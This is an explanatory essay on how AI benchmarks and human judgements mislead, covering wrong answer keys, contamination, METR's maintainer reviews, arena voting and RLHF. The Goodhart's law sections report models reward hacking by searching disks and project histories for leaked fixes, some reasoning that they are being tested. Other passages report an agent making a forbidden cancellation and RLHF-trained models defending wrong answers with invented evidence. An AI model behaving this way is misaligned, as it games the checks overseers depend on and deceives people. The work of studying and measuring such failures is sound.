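| **Reported score** | **93.1%** | **94.3%** |
| Answers that are actually right | 98.1% | At most 91.3% |

Model B scores about one point higher than Model A, although A is better by at least 6.8 points. B's lead comes entirely from questions whose reference answers are wrong, where a model gets a point for answering incorrectly.

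To see when this can happen, let e be the share of wrong keys, s a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and w the share of wrong keys that it repeats. Its score is

(1 − e) × s + e × w

so B overtakes A if

e × (w_B − w_A) > (1 − e) × (s_A − s_B)

In the example, B has to repeat more than 57% of the wrong keys to win. If only 2.9% of the keys were wrong, as in the rough estimate for MMLU, B couldn't catch up even by repeating all of them. With the same share of wrong keys, but a one-point lead for A on the sound questions instead of three, B would need to repeat only about a third. Reversals are therefore most likely among leading models on a nearly solved test, where the gaps are small and most of the remaining "errors" may be due to wrong keys.

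A model is unlikely to repeat 80% of the wrong keys by chance. The obvious explanation is contamination, meaning the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid in SWE-bench because its tasks come from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the human-written fix or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the details and exact fix for the Django task about usernames that end in a line break when given only the task's identifier.

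Contamination especially helps a model on flawed tasks, because the model may remember details that the description leaves out. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, more than enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead of a slightly better programmer with no memory of them.

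A model can also learn a wrong answer without ever seeing the test, if the answer key and the training data draw on the same faulty source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about texts that had since received serious official corrections. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither the original version nor the corrected one. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. All five said that a certain test is optional for plastics that touch food, as in the EU regulation's original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. That answer would count as correct under a key based on the original text. Still, 45% is well below 80%, and it excludes the answers that matched neither version, so model B's figure is realistic only for a model that has seen much of the test.

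### Whether rankings survive

The usual reply is that evaluators mostly want to know which model is better, and a flawed answer key can still rank models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied this possibility. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists familiar complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers tune models to them and that results don't transfer well to the real world. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drive progress despite their faults.

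Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Take a test with yes-or-no answers and suppose that a random share e of the keys is wrong. A model with true accuracy a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

As long as fewer than half the reference answers are wrong, a more accurate model has a higher expected score. If 10% are wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become expected scores of 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 but the order stays the same.

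*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, advises evaluators with unreliable annotators to collect only one label per item. To see why this can work, suppose raters are right 80% of the time and the evaluator can collect 3,000 labels to compare two models. The models differ by 10 percentage points in true accuracy and give different answers to 20% of the questions.

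| | One label each for 3,000 questions | Majority of three labels for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 20% | 10.4% |
| Expected gap between the models | 6.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The single labels contain more errors than the majority labels, but they give a better comparison of the two models because the larger number of questions more than makes up for the extra errors. The majority labels are still better for measuring how accurate either model is.

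Recent audits mostly support the claim about rankings. When *From Small to Large* removed its 125 disputed questions, all 12 models gained two to three points and their order stayed the same, except that two tied models moved slightly apart. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, randomly changed labels in 1,000 simulations, and the rankings barely moved, though the paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

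The results from *HLE-Verified* are more mixed. The table shows four of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested. Repaired questions are those whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
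| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The corrections don't change the order of the models on the full test, but GPT-5.2 moves from third to first on the repaired questions, and it trails Gemini on the full test by 4.9 points instead of 7.1. The ranking under the original key was correct, but the differences between the models were too large. If GPT-5.2 had started two points behind instead of seven, the same corrections would have put it ahead.

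The algebra assumes that errors in the key are independent of the models' own errors. Contamination breaks that assumption, and most audits are unlikely to detect it because they mainly examine questions that models fail. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model often failed. Yue and Vance looked at keys that all 12 models rejected, so they would have missed a wrong key if even one model had memorised it. *From Small to Large* examined every question that all 12 models missed. It examined only 60 of the questions that all 12 got "right", although that group would contain any wrong key that every model had learned. To find such keys, auditors have to check a random sample of the questions that models pass.

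A correct ranking also doesn't help much when a decision depends on the score itself. OpenAI uses coding results under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. If a fifth of the tests reject correct code, a model could be capable enough to need stronger safeguards but score too low to trigger them, and its rank among other models wouldn't reveal this.

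## Whether passing a mechanical check means the work is good

OpenAI's audits found many coding tests that reject correct programs or accept incomplete ones. Even if all of them were repaired, so that a patch passed only if it did what the task asked, a project's maintainers would still want more, because they have to read the code later, explain it to users and keep it working when the rest of the program changes.

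### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares automated tests with human review on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed all of the programmers' tests on 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and considered none fit to merge into the project's main code without more work.

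Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is thin evidence. The types of problem are still informative.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

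The patches that passed were much more likely to have a working core, but they were about as badly tested, documented and formatted as the others. METR estimated that finishing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with better reviewers. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

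The maintainers accepted only about 68% of those human patches. A rejection is therefore weak proof that a patch is bad, and METR adjusts for this by dividing:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

METR's figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced an acceptable patch on about 23%, a gap of 34.9 points before rounding. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 33%, which reduces the gap to 24.2 points. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, but the adjusted averages suggest about 42%.

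The adjustment is the same correction evaluators use for a model judge's error rates, with the false positive rate set to zero. METR therefore assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the gap would be about 28 points. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's stated standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. There is a gap under any of these assumptions, but the 24-point estimate is less precise than it appears.

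METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable. The maintainers checked 31 such patches and found a valid patch for only one task in 27. OpenAI's audits suggest that tests reject good work more often than that. If so, the true gap would be somewhat smaller.

The maintainers named a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed because of poor code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

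Maintainers' fussiness over the last details explains some of the gap but leaves a good deal unexplained. When METR also counted a patch as good if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

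METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise after a review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

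Maintainers may also be harsher on code that looks machine-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how readily they would accept a change that had passed all automated checks. For refactors, which tidy code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI's change than a person's, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and asked about extra human explanation, so the true effect is probably smaller. METR's blind review protects against this prejudice only if maintainers can't recognise a model's style.

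The difference between the two standards matters a lot for forecasts of AI progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of the maintainers accepting its work only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR is more confident that this gap exists than it is about the gap's size, and it found only weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. It also thinks the gap makes the result of one of its earlier trials, in which AI slowed down experienced programmers, a little less surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the newest model in the study, and later ones may do better.

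### Goodhart's law

In METR's first study, Claude sometimes found the human programmers' solution on GitHub. METR threw those attempts out, but an automatic grader would have given them full marks.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In AI the usual term is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Some researchers use that term only for behaviour during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the same kind of behaviour in a model already in use.

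Training can cause this. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard coding tasks. In 900 of them it tries to write a fix, and succeeds 5% of the time. In the other 100 it searches the computer for an existing answer, which it finds 50% of the time. The checker rewards both kinds of success equally, so searching earns ten times as much reward per attempt on average, and training pushes the model towards it. The second row shows the result if the model ends up searching in 900 attempts and trying to write a fix in 100.

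| | Fixes the model wrote | Answers it found | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 50 | 9.5% |
| After training | 5 | 450 | 45.5% |

The pass rate has almost quintupled, but the model itself solves only a ninth as many problems as before. A developer who picked the highest-scoring of several models, without training any, could also mistake a higher pass rate for better problem solving.

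*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that on a SWE-bench task, the model looked through the project's stored history, retrieved the fix that the project's programmers had later written, and edited the code accordingly. In other environments, models were supposed to write code but instead copied working versions from elsewhere on the machine. The researchers removed the leftover copies and histories and protected the test files against changes.

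Removing the answers doesn't necessarily stop a model from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models from Chinese developers 20 hard tasks, three times each, with no later project history and no internet connection. Nearly all of the models searched for the answer anyway, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. Some models looked first for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted ones in its raw storage, and finally across the whole disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that benchmarks sometimes leave the later fix in the project's files. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made only one such search, which was reasonable for its task.

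None of these attempts could succeed, and Gui picked the tasks because they were hard enough to provoke them. The GPT models didn't work with Gui's software, so Gui didn't test them. Gui believes the tested models learned the habit from training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it because Gui trained no models.

Estimates of how often models reward hack vary widely by task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a 2025 METR finding that leading models reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. It also cites a test of 13 models, with rates ranging from 0% for the newest Claude models to 13.9%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which deliberately planted shortcuts in its tasks, 57.1% of model judges' verdicts classed the submitted solution as reward hacking. A prompt stressing valid work lowered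 that figure by only about 6 percentage points.

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such figures into one rate, since exploiting a weak test is different from tampering with the grader. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid exploitable flaws in 21 games and found that how often a model cheats in one setting doesn't predict how often it will in another. An evaluator who wants to know how many passes on a benchmark are genuine therefore has to inspect the runs on that benchmark. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) did this for 1,300 runs, using a model judge that gives a low suspicion score to a first dubious step and a high one only if the submitted work deliberately bypasses the check.

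Another way to detect gaming is to keep some of the tests secret. *SpecBench* (2026) shows agents tests of each feature separately and holds back tests that use several features together. It uses the difference in pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, and this gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The measure overstates reward hacking, because programs written without gaming also tend to fail when features are combined. A large gap is still a problem for someone who wants a working program, whatever its cause.

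### Three ways to grade a customer-service agent

Coding tests check only part of what a maintainer wants. A mechanical check can be a much better guide when it covers most of the job. In tau2-bench, for example, an AI agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change records in a database. The benchmark then compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent took any required actions.

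In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, as agents. The paper compares the benchmark's scoring with a model judge that read the transcripts and with a simple rule based only on whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. When the two disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancelled it even though the airline's policy didn't allow that. The conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed it.

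To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the graders' verdicts. By their labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark passed conversations in which the agent had mishandled the customer's request 7.0% of the time, and the judge did so 39.9% of the time. These mistaken passes made up about 13% of all the benchmark's passes and 42% of the judge's. A pass from the benchmark's final-state check was fairly good evidence that the agent had handled the request well, and much better evidence than a pass from the judge.

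The agent made a forbidden change in 11 of the 120 conversations, and the two annotators considered 55 correct in every respect.

| Grader | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's final-state check | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 0 | 40 |

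The stronger judge caught more of the forbidden changes. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all of them but also marked most of the good work as failing. The rule is less effective than its row suggests, because it doesn't check what a change contains. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In most of those it missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but got the content or timing wrong. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance whether each request calls for a change.

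The final-state check can also pass an agent that broke the company's rules, because the database can still end up as it should be. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the agent's changes violated the policy even though the final state was correct. None of the graders agreed with the human labels on policy compliance more often than a rule that always answers "yes".

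The labels for policy may be part of the problem, because the two annotators' kappa on that question was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on its meaning. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and both worked for the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. The result about forbidden changes is more secure because the annotators had independently agreed about ten of the 11. The main experiment's judge passed all ten.

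### How rarely benchmarks provide this evidence

Im's comparison and METR's are both tests of validity, because they check a score against something closer to what people want to know. Few benchmarks come with one. For their review of construct validity, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 conference articles, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks that remained. Only 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. (The experts' own judgements were noisy. On 46 papers that two of them reviewed, chance-corrected agreement was 0.52.)

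A slightly larger share, 35.2%, compared the results with those of similar benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests measure mathematical ability, their scores should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

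Agreement between benchmarks can't reveal a flaw they all share. Three coding benchmarks that score patches by running tests may rank models in the same order without any of them measuring whether people can read the code. METR could detect this problem because it used a different kind of evidence.

In their review, Bean and colleagues show how a sound check can be used to support too broad a claim. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score may be accurate for those questions and still not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also warn that a test may measure skills by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model that knows the answer may lose points for formatting it incorrectly. They recommend testing such skills separately.

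### How far better checks can close the gap

One reply to METR is that developers should write checks for what its maintainers wanted but the tests didn't cover. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has gone furthest in doing this. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into grading criteria.

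Several of the problems METR complains about are easy to check automatically. A program can check formatting and flag a patch that changes files it had no reason to touch. It can also run the tests a model writes on the original, broken code, where they should fail, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. For the rest, such as readability, a model judge marks the patch against the maintainer's written criteria. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential.

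Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the current version in October 2026, at 45.5%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The benchmark is the closest later counterpart to METR's study, and its results suggest that recent models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. They don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the scores are weighted totals instead of merge rates, and Cognition doesn't report how often the same patches passed ordinary tests. The benchmark also comes from a company that sells coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* is an outside description of the previous version, but its results come from Cognition's leaderboard.

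Others reply that maintainers also want taste, which no check will capture. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is the same as if it had used the new function throughout, so no test of the program's behaviour could detect the difference, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria.

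The maintainer's preference has a practical reason, though it looks like taste. If someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of each will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer is predicting that the shortcut will cause trouble one day. This factual prediction could be wrong, but nobody can check it when the patch arrives. Other preferences, such as how to name things, are closer to pure convention. The project has to settle on something, and a patch is wrong only because it departs from that choice.

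Better checks can therefore close much of the gap, but some do it by applying a human judgement automatically. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective", since the maintainer decides which criteria are essential and how much weight the others get. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about a customer, Cognition's Silas Alberti says "we trust no eval". When Cognition chooses models for its own use, it considers such scores as well as the opinions of the developers with the best taste, who try each new model on a real day's work and see whether they would keep the code.

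Developers can also keep code that doesn't do what it claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to improve performance. When the researchers measured the results, 18 of the changes delivered the intended improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. Whether a program runs faster is an objective question, and a timing test would have been a better guide than the maintainers' approval.

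## Whether people's judgements track the facts

People can badly misjudge speed even in their own work, which makes it easy to merge an optimisation without timing it. The best evidence is METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

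The coin toss matters because a developer who finishes a task in an hour with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Over many tasks, random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the difference in average time estimates the effect of AI. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
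| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers finished the study believing that AI had cut the time their work took by a fifth, when it had added about that much. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how working with AI compared with working by hand, and they never did the same task both ways.

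Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. Developers may have mistaken less effort for less time, though the trial didn't test this.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. But it's much easier to say how long a task took than how long it would have taken under other conditions. If everyone understated their times by a tenth in both groups, the percentage difference wouldn't change.

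The trial's size and setting are more serious limitations. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which probably left AI with less to add, and the tools are long out of date. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects programmers' speed today, though it is still good evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work.

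### How the next measurement failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR warned that the data were an unreliable guide to the real effect.

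The main problem was selection. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept random assignment.

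Suppose a developer has 20 tasks. Ten take an hour each with or without AI, and the other ten take five hours each by hand and one hour each with AI. AI would cut her total time from 60 hours to 20. If she submits only the first ten tasks, the trial will show no difference from using AI, even if she records every minute correctly. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it doesn't correct for the tasks that developers leave out.

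Smaller problems included one developer who completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and others who ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, largely because participants said so. It had to interpret its measurements using developers' impressions, which it had already shown to be unreliable.

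In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR warned that such answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality". Only about 2% of the people it emailed had replied, and two questions designed to produce roughly equivalent answers did not. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

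METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to discount their impressions, or discounted them too much. The survey can't show which is true because it has no measured result to compare the answers with.

Researchers can prevent selection of tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and the script's running time is an objective measure. However, the pilot covers only one task and can't show how much either model helps compared with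 no AI.

### Votes on mathematics questions

People who vote on chatbots' answers are often poorly placed to judge whether those answers are correct, since they may not know the answers to their own questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, checked this with 8,035 mathematics prompts from Arena, using votes cast between April and July 2025. GPT-5.2 identified 2,773 of these prompts as having a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked both responses to each prompt as right or wrong, and the researchers kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed.

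In 23% of these cases, one response was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time and the wrong one at most 26% of the time, since the remainder may include ties. Their mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

This is much better than guessing, but correctness still decides only a minority of the votes. In 67% of cases both responses were right, and voters picked a winner in 56% of those. Out of 1,000 prompts, voters would therefore pick a right answer over a wrong one about 170 times and pick between two right answers about 375 times. A model could gain more votes by improving its explanations than by getting more answers right.

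Voters can reasonably prefer one correct answer to another, because a clear derivation is more useful than a bare number. Their preferences vary, though. Half of the winning answers were concise, and nearly as many were elaborate. Some choices are probably arbitrary. Arena's data include more than 1,000 prompts that are just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner 79% of the time even though the replies often differed little.

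The 74% figure relies on two AI models to decide which answers are right. Models often share mistakes, and a shared mistake makes voters look worse than they are. If the models swapped the right and wrong answers in 5% of the mixed pairs, a measured 74% would mean that voters were right about 77% of the time. But the researchers also left out 630 prompts on which the models disagreed. Those were probably harder, and voters may have done worse on them.

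Voters also seem to rely on signs of accuracy without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on AI models that search the web, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in the statistical model that predicted votes. This is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more material.

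### Style control

Arena tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, called style control. It adds terms for the style of the two answers to Arena's usual Bradley-Terry model, so that each vote depends on

(strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + c₃ × (difference in bold text) + c₄ × (difference in lists)

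A program estimates the strengths and the four style coefficients together. Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference is therefore 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 words. Length mattered most. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

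Style control has the same weakness as the length correction for model judges, because a style feature associated with votes isn't necessarily a source of bias. If longer medical answers win because they include a warning that shorter ones leave out, the adjustment takes credit away from models that give the warning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that working through the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

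*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether adjusted rankings are more accurate, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. The study measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, counting only the text that voters had seen by the time they voted.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. With the other features and the identity of the models held constant, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and an extra standard deviation of vocabulary variety with 16.8%. For two evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means a 52.6% chance of winning instead of 50%. The features are hard to separate because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists. Analysed without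 the other features, bold text was associated with 27% higher odds.

Even modest associations like these can change a ranking considerably, because models differ consistently in style. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. To see whether the new order was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with tests that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and had scores for 38 of the models.

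| Compar:IA ranking | Correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for all features | 0.64 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks with enough models to compare, although every difference was within the margin of error. If the adjustment had mainly removed bias, we would expect the correlation to rise. But the benchmarks are an imperfect standard, because people may ask chatbots for things that benchmarks don't test. A ranking could therefore become more useful to people while agreeing less with the benchmarks.

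People may rely less on formatting when they spend longer with a model. In conversations with a single request, extra bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues say that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. They recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side until then.

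### Arena's fact checker

Style control does not check whether an answer's statements are false, although the worry behind it is that a polished answer can hide false statements. On July 14, 2026, Arena launched a factuality ranking in which AI models check the statements.

Arena takes a random sample of the pairs people have voted on and extracts individual claims from each response. It keeps only those that someone could check on the web, so a claim about a president's age counts, but a claim that the president is doing a good job does not. Search agents look for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena then averages the probabilities for each response, and the response with the higher average wins the factual comparison. A larger gap counts as a stronger win. To produce the ranking, a program looks for the model strengths that give the smallest value of

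(1 − w) × (misfit with the votes) + w × (misfit with the factual comparisons)

where w is 25% by default. Users can switch this ranking on, but the standard one still uses votes alone.

The comparison uses the average probability that a response's claims are true, so it favours cautious responses. If response A makes five claims with an average probability of 90% and response B makes ten with an average of 80%, A wins, although B contains about eight true claims and A only four or five. A response with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false. A model that makes no checkable claims therefore never loses a factual comparison, and Arena relies on the votes to keep such a model from ranking near the top.

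Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims in this way and judged 87% of those from ordinary chats to be true. Across models, factuality had only a weak positive correlation with popularity. Claude models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

The weak correlation is some evidence that voters don't reliably notice and punish false claims, since if they did, the popular models should also be the accurate ones. It isn't conclusive, because voters may notice a small error but forgive it if the rest of the answer is useful. They may also not care about some of the errors, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as "very pedantic".

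The truth source here is still a fact, but the fact checker that does the scoring is also an AI system and can be wrong. Arena calibrates it against a gold set of claims with verified labels. If the calibration works, about 80% of the claims to which the checker gives an 80% probability will be true. This makes averages over many claims more trustworthy, but the calibration may be worse for some subjects than others. For example, answers on law and government had the lowest factuality scores, which may be because the models are less accurate on law or because legal claims are harder for the checker to verify.

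### Flattery and persuasive errors

Voters' mistakes matter more when developers use votes to train models, because a model can then learn to produce the errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

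People approved the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the type of reward, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass the simple tests people wrote to check them.

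In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. In the story task, the reward model scored answers without seeing the story. The model being trained saw such a short extract that it couldn't have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. They repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

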